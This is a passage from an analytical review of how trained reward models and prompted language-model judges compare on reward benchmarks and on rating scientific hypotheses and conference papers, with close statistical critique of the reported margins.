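| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
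| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (trained) | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (trained) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

The top four scored within a point of each other, so their order means little. The differences within domains are much larger. Gemini led the trained models by 11 points in maths and by more than 13 in instruction following, but trailed them in safety, focus and factuality.

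In a later version of the paper, a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5. With this many prompts, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about three points, so the 4.6-point gap is probably real. The lead is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the reward model by 12.2 points in maths but trails it by 17.9 in Focus, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Excluding Focus reduces the reward model's average lead to 2.0 points, which is within the margin of error, while excluding maths instead increases it to about 8 points. The size of the lead therefore depends on how much weight a user gives each skill, and the benchmark weights them equally only by convention.

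Focus scores seem to depend heavily on a reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two different sets of preferences. With a set called the Tulu mix, the best version scored 71.3 on Focus. With the Skywork mix, from the developer of the current leader, it scored 93.7, but its factuality score fell from 74.3 to 62.9. The 22-point gain on Focus is larger than the leader's advantage over Gemini in this domain. Focus also follows the design of the first benchmark's Chat Hard section, so developers who had worked on their Chat Hard scores may have been well prepared for the new benchmark.

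The maths result may be more relevant to judging papers than the result on spotting off-topic replies. Reviewers need to follow an argument and notice where it fails, but the ability to spot an off-topic reply is of little use to them because conference submissions are not rival answers to one question. This reasoning is based on what the domains contain, and it doesn't establish that a model good at school and college maths can check a research paper.

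Malik and colleagues tested each prompted model in two ways, by showing it all four answers at once and asking for the best, and by asking it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. They reported the better result, which favoured the prompted models. However, companies' safety filters may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain, which would lower a prompted model's score for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

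The table can't show whether training helps, because its "LM-as-a-judge" category includes both LMUnit, which was trained to evaluate text, and models not trained as judges, such as Gemini. The prompted models in the table also date from 2025 or earlier and have since had several successors, so the 4.6 points reflect only the models available in 2025.

### Hard questions favour models that reason

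The two kinds of model rank in the opposite order on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with checkable answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 resulting pairs contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so differences in style do little to show which is right.

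| Judge | Kind | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Skywork judge, Llama 3.1 70B | Trained, writes its verdict | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
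| GPT-4o | Prompted | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

The two leaders in this table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini beat the best reward model by more than 16 points, and its score rose from 70.6 to 80.9 as the researchers let it reason for longer. A scalar reward model can't reason for longer, because it reads the text once and returns a number. None of the five reward models tested got more than 55% of the 42 coding pairs right, which is about chance for a reward model.

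Tan and colleagues also conclude that reward models generally outperform ordinary prompted judges and match much stronger ones. Their scoring rule makes this doubtful, because they showed each pair in both orders, which lowers the score for guessing to about 25% for a prompted judge but leaves it at 50% for a scalar reward model. Skywork's reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, but Claude would have scored higher if each pair had appeared in only one order. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and with one order per pair it would have matched the reward model if its verdict depended on the order in as few as 15% of pairs. Its score is also much better than guessing, though Tan and colleagues treat it as near-random.

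GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had produced all the answers and the researchers had picked questions it found difficult. When they rebuilt the test with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

Two of Skywork's judges can be compared with the Llama models they were trained from, because they write their verdicts and were tested under the same rule as those models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% before training and 53.4% after, and the 70-billion-parameter model went from 52.3% to 57.4%. The smaller model's gain is too large to be chance, although a difference in prompts may account for part of it. The larger model's gain could be chance in a sample of 350 pairs. Even after training, both scored far below o3-mini, which was not trained as a judge.

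On JudgeBench, models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. A strong general model may therefore judge well because it can solve the problem and check which of the two answers matches its own. A reviewer can rarely do this with a research paper, because the paper's main result is supposed to be new.

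### Longer texts

The answers in most reward benchmarks are much shorter than a paper. Huang and colleagues built a test with answers that average about 3,000 tokens and sometimes exceed 30,000. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. The judge picks the better of two answers in maths and the best of four in the other categories.

The two kinds of judge scored about the same overall. The best reward model scored 74.9, GPT-4.1 scored 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to support Huang and colleagues' claim that classifiers perform better overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2, scored 71.5 here, below GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its results may contain an error. Both Skywork V2 models scored above 85 on question answering, where no other model exceeded 62, and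 did unusually badly on retrieved documents, a pattern that swapping the two columns would produce. Huang and colleagues also report a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model, almost ten points lower than Malik's team reported.

General models again did better in maths, where Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.2% of the pairs right and the best reward model got 78.7%. A rule determined which maths solutions were correct, so this result doesn't depend on another model's scoring. In the other four areas, GPT-4o scored the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices, which might have helped prompted judges. It didn't help GPT-4o much, since GPT-4o scored only 60.9 overall as a judge.

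How the judges were asked to evaluate answers affected scores more than the kind of judge did. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each answer separately instead of picking the best, its score fell from 73.6 to 40.8, and GPT-4.1's fell from 74.6 to 53.1. The models often gave several answers the same rating, and the scoring rule counted any tie for first place as an error. Scalar reward models almost never produce ties, so a comparison based on separate ratings would have shown them far ahead of the prompted models. Many tests of prompted judges on scientific papers also use separate ratings.

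Trained judges that write their verdicts did worst. Huang and colleagues tested three, and none scored above 57.3 on the four areas where each question has four answers. Their developers had trained them to compare two answers, and when given four or asked for a score, they often replied in a form that the researchers couldn't use. The share of unusable replies ranged from 8% to 74%.

Huang's team also inserted false statements or harmful phrases into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o detected fewer of them as the answers got longer, particularly those in the middle. An older Skywork reward model was less affected by length but was more accurate when the errors came near the end. Most conference papers are at least as long as the longest of these answers, so both weaknesses could matter for reviewing. But the experiment covered only one general model and one reward model, and GPT-4o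 is much weaker than current models.

### A high score doesn't make a good training signal

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark score predicts how well a reward model improves another model's answers. They had an 8-billion-parameter language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per question, a method called best-of-N sampling. Reward models with higher scores on RewardBench 2 tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

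The benchmark predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO to train a language model with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores between about 50 and 69 all raised that average to around 60, and the lowest-scoring of those nine did slightly better than the highest-scoring. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17, 72.9, raised the average only to 54.5, although it had produced the best results of the 17 in best-of-N sampling.

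Malik and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch of origins. The reward models that worked well came from the same family as the language model they were training and had learned from similar prompts, while the most accurate one came from a different family. Some minimum accuracy was still necessary. Reward models deliberately degraded with reversed preferences trained the language model poorly, and the worst of them lowered its average score to 38.0. Above that minimum, extra accuracy brought no visible benefit. The researchers recommend copying the method behind a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

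The same distinction would apply to a judge of papers. The most accurate judge is a reasonable choice for picking the most promising of several drafts, though the 0.87 comes from tasks much simpler than research. But that judge may not give the best reward for training a model to write better papers. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were scalar, so the experiment doesn't show how prompted judges would have done.

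### Preferences without a right answer

None of these benchmarks has a section on judging research papers. A more basic difference from paper reviewing is that most of their items have one demonstrably right answer. Reviewers of papers often disagree, and there is no way to look up who was correct.

Prior Sets is the part of the original RewardBench that most resembles judging papers. Lambert and colleagues counted it at half weight, partly because it is noisy. They report that labellers of such data disagreed so often that accuracy on some of these sets can't exceed 60% to 70%. Two reviewers of the same paper agree at a similar rate. In the 2024 results, the best reward model scored 75.3 on Prior Sets and GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.6. The lead was under two points even though some reward models had been trained on other parts of the same datasets, an advantage GPT-4 may not have had.

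Malik and colleagues deliberately left this kind of item out of RewardBench 2 to avoid rewarding one group's subjective preferences. The benchmark's table therefore shows which judges can find a factual error or an off-topic answer, but almost nothing about which can predict what a community of experts will value. Researchers have tested that separately by having some of RewardBench's leading models judge scientific ideas.

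## Judges trained on reviewers' and scientists' ratings

The reward models that lead RewardBench do little better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas a scientist will rate higher. Bao and colleagues tested three, including the leader of RewardBench 2, and none agreed with the scientists on more than 55% of pairs. A model they trained on scientists' ratings reached between 62% and 69% in biology. That is much better than the reward models built for chat, but its advantage over general-purpose models is much smaller than it looks.

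### From ratings to pairs

Bao and colleagues had scientists rate hypotheses rather than papers. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract the puzzle behind each paper without the authors' answer. One puzzle is why borrowers repay group loans, in which every member is liable if one defaults, more often than similar borrowers repay individual loans. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, typically one to three sentences long, and each author received five to rate.

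The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on four qualities: novelty, feasibility (how easily an experiment could test it), probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it. Participants had to answer practice questions on the definitions correctly before starting.

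Three models from 2025 rated the same hypotheses under the same definitions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. Their ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings was no higher than 0.35 on any quality. When Bao and colleagues told the models to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9, the standard deviation of the models' ratings grew by only 0.33 points.

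To train their own judge, the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons. They compared only hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so it didn't matter that some scientists are stricter than others. If a scientist gave one hypothesis a 7 for novelty and the next a 4, the first was the right answer for that pair. They dropped ties. Five hypotheses make ten possible pairs, but the researchers used only the four consecutive ones (first and second, second and third, and so on). With all ten, the model got nearly 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones, a sign that it had memorised the examples. They held out 5,000 pairs for testing.

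The model was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. It returns a separate reward for novelty, feasibility and probability, and training adds up the losses for the three. Each loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin, the variant described earlier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - \lambda m).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward of the hypothesis the scientist rated higher minus the reward of the other, $m$ is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts.

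It isn't clear that the margin helped. Bao and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and found that 1 worked best for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine. This may be because the size of the gap depends partly on how each person uses the scale, not only on how firm their preference is.

### Equal scores counted as errors

The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist. The prompted models rated each hypothesis separately and, in another test, chose the better of the two.

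| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B trained and tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on all fields, range over the four fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate ratings | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |
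| DeepSeek R1, separate ratings | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate ratings | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |

Gemini's 30% on novelty is far below chance, so poor judgment alone probably doesn't explain it. Bao and colleagues don't say explicitly how they scored ties, but their rule implies that ties counted as errors, because a verdict was correct only if it favored the same hypothesis as the scientist's. They also attribute the below-chance results to the models' habit of giving both hypotheses similar scores, and they note that direct comparison helps because it doesn't allow ties.

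If Gemini was right on 53% of the pairs it scored differently, the same share as in direct comparison, it must have given equal scores in about 43% of all pairs. Counting each tie as half right would raise its accuracy from 30% to about 52%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives ties in about 30% of pairs and raises its accuracy on novelty from 43% to about 58%. The scalar reward models almost never give equal scores, so their results near 50% do show that they couldn't predict the scientists' choices.

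Bao and colleagues distrust the direct comparisons because the models' answers changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question. That is a serious defect in a judge, but it is unlikely to explain the 61% accuracy. If the better hypothesis comes first about half the time, a bias towards the first one pulls accuracy towards 50%. Asking in both orders and combining the answers would be more likely to raise accuracy than lower it.

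Another mismatch is that the headline results of 62% to 69% come from a model trained and tested on biology, while the other judges' results cover all four fields. The model trained on every field is the fairer comparison. Its accuracy, weighted by each field's share of the original preprints, is about 63% for novelty, 59% for feasibility and 65% for probability. Compared with o4-mini in direct comparison, that is two points higher for novelty, the same for feasibility and four points higher for probability. Each difference has a margin of error of about two points.

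So the trained judge's average advantage over the best prompted model is about two points, compared with the 14 that Bao and colleagues report over the best reward model. Its other advantages are that it is small, doesn't need to search the web and gives the same answer whichever idea comes first. But the test offers little evidence that it judges ideas better than the general models of 2025, and doesn't cover those of 2026. The judge also beats the human figure of 61.0%, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the human figure comes from different reviewers scoring whole papers, whereas each pair here comes from one person.

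### Predicting what a scientist believes

The trained judge also had information that was not given to the models prompted to compare hypotheses directly. Its input included the scientist's own hypotheses from the paper, presented as their perspective on the puzzle. The direct-comparison prompt contained only the background and the two hypotheses.

This information is useful because scientists' ratings depend heavily on how close an idea is to their own. Bao and colleagues measured closeness by embedding similarity, which is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning. A 0.2 rise in similarity was associated with a novelty rating about 0.6 points lower and a probability rating about 0.7 points higher. A judge could therefore get many pairs right by learning that scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel. The lower novelty ratings are partly reasonable, since an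 idea the scientist has already had isn't new to them, but the rubric defined novelty relative to the background text, not the rater's own thinking.

The prompted models gained little from the same information when they rated hypotheses separately. It helped in most settings, but not significantly for o4-mini Deep Research, whose novelty ratings became less accurate. That could mean that training taught Qwen to use a scientist's perspective, which would help it predict that scientist's opinion but would be less useful for deciding which idea is best. Bao and colleagues report no version of the trained judge without the scientist's hypotheses, so the size of this effect is unknown.

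Other results suggest that the model learned the preferences of particular groups. In biology, which had the most data, the specialised model beat the general one by about five points on novelty and feasibility. A model trained only on novelty did worse than chance at picking the more feasible hypothesis, choosing it in 41% to 49% of pairs, depending on the field. Scientists evidently tend to see novel ideas as harder to test.

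No one tested the hypotheses experimentally, so the judge learned to predict how probable scientists think they are. It would score just as well if the scientists were all wrong in the same way. Predicting scientists' beliefs is a reasonable goal for software that suggests projects to a particular scientist, but using those predictions as a reward for automated research is risky because they would favour ideas close to what researchers already think.

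### Learning the rating scale

Judges trained on reviews of full papers have an even larger lead, at least in how close their ratings are to people's. Idahl and Ahmadi (2025), in *OpenReviewer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews whose writers had reported fairly high confidence. The model reads a paper's main text and references, but not the appendix, and writes a review with a rating. They compared it with general models on 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, giving every model the same instructions and converting all ratings to a 1-to-10 scale.

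| Judge | Average rating | Average error | Matched at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | | |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 7.7 | 2.34 | 23.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 7.6 | 2.77 | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 8.1 | 2.95 | 14.0% |

In the last row, training cut a single model's average error by two-thirds. Idahl and Ahmadi conclude that training on reviews overcomes language models' tendency to be too favourable. The results support that, but they don't show that the trained model is better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

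A judge that gave every paper a 5.4 would have done about as well as OpenReviewer, whose average error was 0.96. The human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If that describes the papers' average ratings, and those averages roughly follow a bell curve, this judge's average error would also be 0.96. Matching one of several reviewers is not difficult either. If a fifth of all ratings were 6s and reviewers rated independently, a judge that always answered 6 would match at least one of four reviewers on 59% of papers.

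GPT-4o's error is almost entirely a constant offset. It rated papers about 2.3 points too high on average, and its average error was 2.34 points. The published averages and spreads suggest that subtracting 2.3 points from every rating would have reduced its error to about 1 point, close to OpenReviewer's. The same correction would have helped Claude less, because its ratings varied more from paper to paper.

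OpenReviewer seems to do more than repeat the average rating. The spreads of its ratings and errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the reviewers' average, under the same assumption about the human ratings. But the published figures for GPT-4o are too coarsely rounded for a similar estimate, and Idahl and Ahmadi report no rank correlation for any model. The safest reading is that training taught the model what ratings machine-learning reviewers tend to give. This is useful to an author who wants a realistic forecast, though a short calibration step can teach a general model the same thing.

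Comparisons of the written reviews don't settle which kind of judge is better. When GPT-4o compared OpenReviewer's reviews and its own with human reviews, it rated OpenReviewer's as closer on 60% of papers and its own as closer on 30%. This comparison measures similarity to human reviews, which is what fine-tuning aims for, and doesn't show whether the criticisms were correct. In the planted-error tests described earlier, two open-weight models tuned to write reviews missed nearly all of the errors.

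### Ranking papers on the same test

A better test of judgement is whether the trained judge ranks papers more like the reviewers do. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, March 2025) compared a very simple trained judge with the Sakana reviewer, a prompted judge built for the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers automatically. On a sample of ICLR 2024 papers, the trained judge's scores correlated at 0.330 with the reviewers' average, compared with 0.161 for the Sakana reviewer. A single human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.412 with the average of the others.

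The trained judge used only the title and abstract, while the Sakana reviewer uses the full manuscript. Hoepner and colleagues converted the abstract into an embedding with SPECTER2, an existing model for scientific text, and trained a small network to predict a score from it. Training took at most 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The judge could not have checked a proof or an experiment, so it must have learned which topics and claims reviewers tend to reward. Claims of large improvements over existing systems stood out among the phrases that raised its scores.

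The result shows that reading more of a paper doesn't guarantee a better ranking. But the gap between the two judges could be chance, because with only 200 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.12. Hoepner and colleagues also tested another prompted judge, which compares two papers at a time. It agreed with the reviewers on 54.8% of ICLR pairs and 55.2% of NeurIPS pairs. Trained judges that again saw only the abstract agreed on 58.3% and 58.5%.

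These judges' skill was specific to the conference they were trained on. Separate versions for ICLR and NeurIPS got nearly 60% of pairs right, but one trained on all the venues on OpenReview together got 50.6%, no better than guessing. Hoepner and colleagues point out that reviewing standards and topics differ between venues. But a judge that had learned what makes research good in general should have improved with more data from more venues. The trained judges' lead also disappears against a better judge that was only prompted. In the test by Qin and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a rank correlation of up to 0.387 on papers from the same ICLR round.

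*DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of two trained judges and several prompted ones. The older trained judge, CycleReviewer, is described in *CycleResearcher* (2024). It reads a complete paper, writes reviews as several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. Its developers built it as a generative reward model for training another model to write papers.

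The newer judge, DeepReviewer-14B, comes from Zhu and colleagues themselves. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, but not on the raw reviews. Other language models first expanded each set of reviews into a chain of steps that searches the literature for similar work, merges the reviewers' points with the authors' replies, and checks each criticism against the paper. DeepReviewer learned to produce the whole chain. These are the results on ICLR 2025 papers, with the prompted models all using the AI Scientist's instructions:

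| Judge | Kind | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | Trained | 0.92 | 0.40 | 64.0% |
| CycleReviewer-70B | Trained | 1.21 | 0.27 | 59.3% |
| CycleReviewer-8B | Trained | 1.21 | 0.28 | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Prompted | 1.79 | 0.30 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 1.81 | 0.32 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Prompted | 1.65 | 0.26 | 60.4% |
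| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 1.35 | −0.02 | 51.7% |

All three trained judges had smaller rating errors than any prompted model in the table, but they had almost no advantage at ranking pairs of papers. DeepReviewer beat o1 by 0.8 points, and both CycleReviewers did worse than o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two strongest reasoning models tested. As with OpenReviewer, training mostly corrected how high or low the ratings were overall.

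Even DeepReviewer's lead in rank correlation, 0.40 against 0.32, may be due to chance. Four of the decision accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for prompted models match, to four decimal places, a whole number of correct decisions out of 101. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests that they ran these models on about 100 papers instead of the full test set of 634. With 101 papers, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.49.

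DeepReviewer also matched 68.8% of the ICLR 2025 decisions, compared with o1's 41.7%, but rejecting every paper in the test set would have matched 68.9%. On the ICLR 2024 papers, DeepReviewer matched 64.1% of decisions, while rejecting every paper would have matched 56%. This is better evidence that it can tell accepted papers from rejected ones. The test papers were a random 10% sample from the same two conference rounds that supplied its training data, so it had learned from the same community of reviewers whose verdicts it had to predict.

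The evidence for the quality of DeepReviewer's written reviews is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that they beat o1's reviews 88% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 80%. But the judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had also produced part of the text that DeepReviewer was trained to imitate, so it may have rated reviews in its own style more highly. In other comparisons, prompted systems did better than trained ones. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a prompted system that divides reviewing among several agents had overall win rates above 99% against both CycleReviewer models.

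### Trained judges against the models of 2026

The most careful comparison with recent frontier models is in *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026). Its judge learns from accept-or-reject decisions instead of ratings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, on screenshots of each paper's pages, after removing authors' names and other signs of the outcome. The model outputs a single word, Accept or Reject, and the probability it gives to "Accept" is the paper's score. Half of the papers in both the training and test sets were accepted, so always rejecting would be right 50% of the time.

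PaperScorer matched 68% of decisions on papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, 2.7 points more than the best of the frontier models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Idahl and Ahmadi, Konan and colleagues corrected for differences in how models use the rating scale. They found that GPT-5.5 rejected far too many papers by default, although its ratings ranked them fairly well. They therefore used a small separate sample to set a new cut-off wherever this improved accuracy.

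With this correction, the trained judge leads by only 2.7 points, which is near the limit of what chance could produce on a test set of at most 2,500 papers. If the scores follow bell curves, PaperScorer's 68% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, and the best frontier model's 65.3% to about 0.71. PaperScorer is therefore roughly as good as one outside human reviewer, by the estimate given earlier, and the best frontier model is slightly worse. Konan and colleagues estimate from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment that even an ideal judge would match only about 80% of decisions on a balanced test.

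In a second test, on machine-learning papers from the preprint site arXiv, PaperScorer scored 77% and led by 9.0 points. The labels in this test are less reliable, because Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings, and some of those papers may never have been submitted. Many accepted papers were also uploaded after review, when their authors could already have improved them. A judge trained on the same collection can learn such differences between the two groups, an advantage that a prompted model lacks. The larger lead on arXiv is therefore weaker evidence of better judgement than the small lead on ICLR.

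Konan and colleagues also found signs that PaperScorer relies on fairly superficial features. It was more accurate with page images than with extracted text, which leaves out the figures and layout. Shrinking a whole paper into one image made it only slightly less accurate, even though much of the text must then be hard to read. A version with 3 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 7 billion. Accuracy should have fallen more with these changes if PaperScorer were checking the papers' arguments. Good figures and clear organisation may well go with careful research, so they can be legitimate predictors of decisions, but they would be a poor guide if authors started to optimise for them.

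PaperScorer has one advantage that the cut-off doesn't fully explain. It was accurate on both the highest-rated and lowest-rated papers, while the frontier models reliably recognised only the lowest-rated ones. This fits the earlier finding that prompted models hardly distinguish talks from posters. But PaperScorer had trained on other papers from the same conference rounds, so it could have learned which topics and styles were in favour that year. Every judge was close to chance on papers with middling ratings.

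Newer general models may already have closed the gap. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares prompted models with single human reviewers on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.44 with the average of two reviewers, while a third reviewer reached 0.23. On another 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, while a single reviewer reached 0.14. The samples are small, and the margins of error for all three differences just include zero.

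DeepReviewer's 0.40 on ICLR 2025 papers can't be compared directly with these figures, because reviewers now agree with each other much less. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper before the authors replied, equivalent to about 56% agreement on pairs of papers. On 60 of those papers, single human ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with GPT-5.1's ratings and 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while the two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with each other.

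Under the simple noise model used earlier, the ICLR 2027 figure of 0.20 means that even a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion would reach only about 0.5 against the average of two reviewers. Claude's 0.44 is close to that limit. Some of Claude's agreement with the reviewers may come from reviews written by other language models, which were already common in 2026. Weak agreement between reviewers also makes training harder, because each rating contains more noise. A trained judge can average out much of this noise over thousands of papers, but it will also learn any preference that machine-written reviews share.

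How a model is asked to score papers can matter more than training does. On ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6 Astra's AUROC was 0.51 with ratings and 0.72 with percentiles, which place a paper relative to others. GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 0.49 to 0.66 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.84 to 0.92, although the ICLR decisions were already public and Gemini may have seen them. Astra's gain of about 0.2 is roughly five times PaperScorer's estimated AUROC lead over the best frontier model. Konan and colleagues had asked their prompted models for ratings from 1 to 10.

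## Judges trained on citation counts

Reviewers' ratings are hard to find outside machine learning, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Citations exist in every field, and each one records another researcher's decision to refer to the paper. Tong and colleagues used citation counts to train Scientific Judge, which reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations.

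### From citations to a reward

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The paper with more citations was the right answer. To leave out close calls, they required the two counts to differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A difference of 8 is therefore enough for a pair with 20 and 12 citations, but not for one with 30 and 22. This produced 720,341 pairs, of which 83% are in physics, 10% in computer science and 4% in maths.

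Training follows the method outlined in the first section. Each of the model's answers to a pair earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it picks the right paper and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's advantage, or weight in training, is that reward measured against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In the earlier example, six of eight answers were right and each wrong one got −1.73. The model therefore learns most from a right answer on a pair it usually gets wrong, and from a mistake on a pair it usually gets right.

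Tong and colleagues used eight answers per pair. They limited each update so that it stops raising an answer's probability after a 25% increase and stops lowering it after a 20% decrease.

### An overall lead of eleven pairs

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The citation gap in each pair had to be at least 32 and at least half of the higher count. This is stricter than the rule for the training pairs, so the test pairs are probably easier to judge than most of those. Every judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The numbers of pairs in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

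| Judge | Computer science (248 pairs) | Maths (204) | Physics (340) | Other fields (208) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on all fields | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on computer science only | 82.7 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 62.5 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
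| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all fields | 82.7 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on computer science only | 83.5 | 87.3 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |

Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, which is far more than chance could explain. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is much less secure. The standard error, which measures the typical effect of chance in the choice of test pairs, is

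$$\sqrt{\frac{0.827 \times 0.173}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points, for Scientific Judge, and about the same for GPT-5.4. If each judge had faced its own sample of 1,000 pairs, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The observed difference is 1.1.

Scientific Judge got 827 pairs right and GPT-5.4 got 816. Both judged the same pairs, which can make a small difference more reliable, but not enough here to show that Scientific Judge is better. The results by field show that Scientific Judge alone was right on at least 23 pairs and GPT-5.4 alone on at least 12. Even if those 35 pairs were the only disagreements, two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The true number of disagreements is probably much higher, which would make the evidence for a real lead even weaker.

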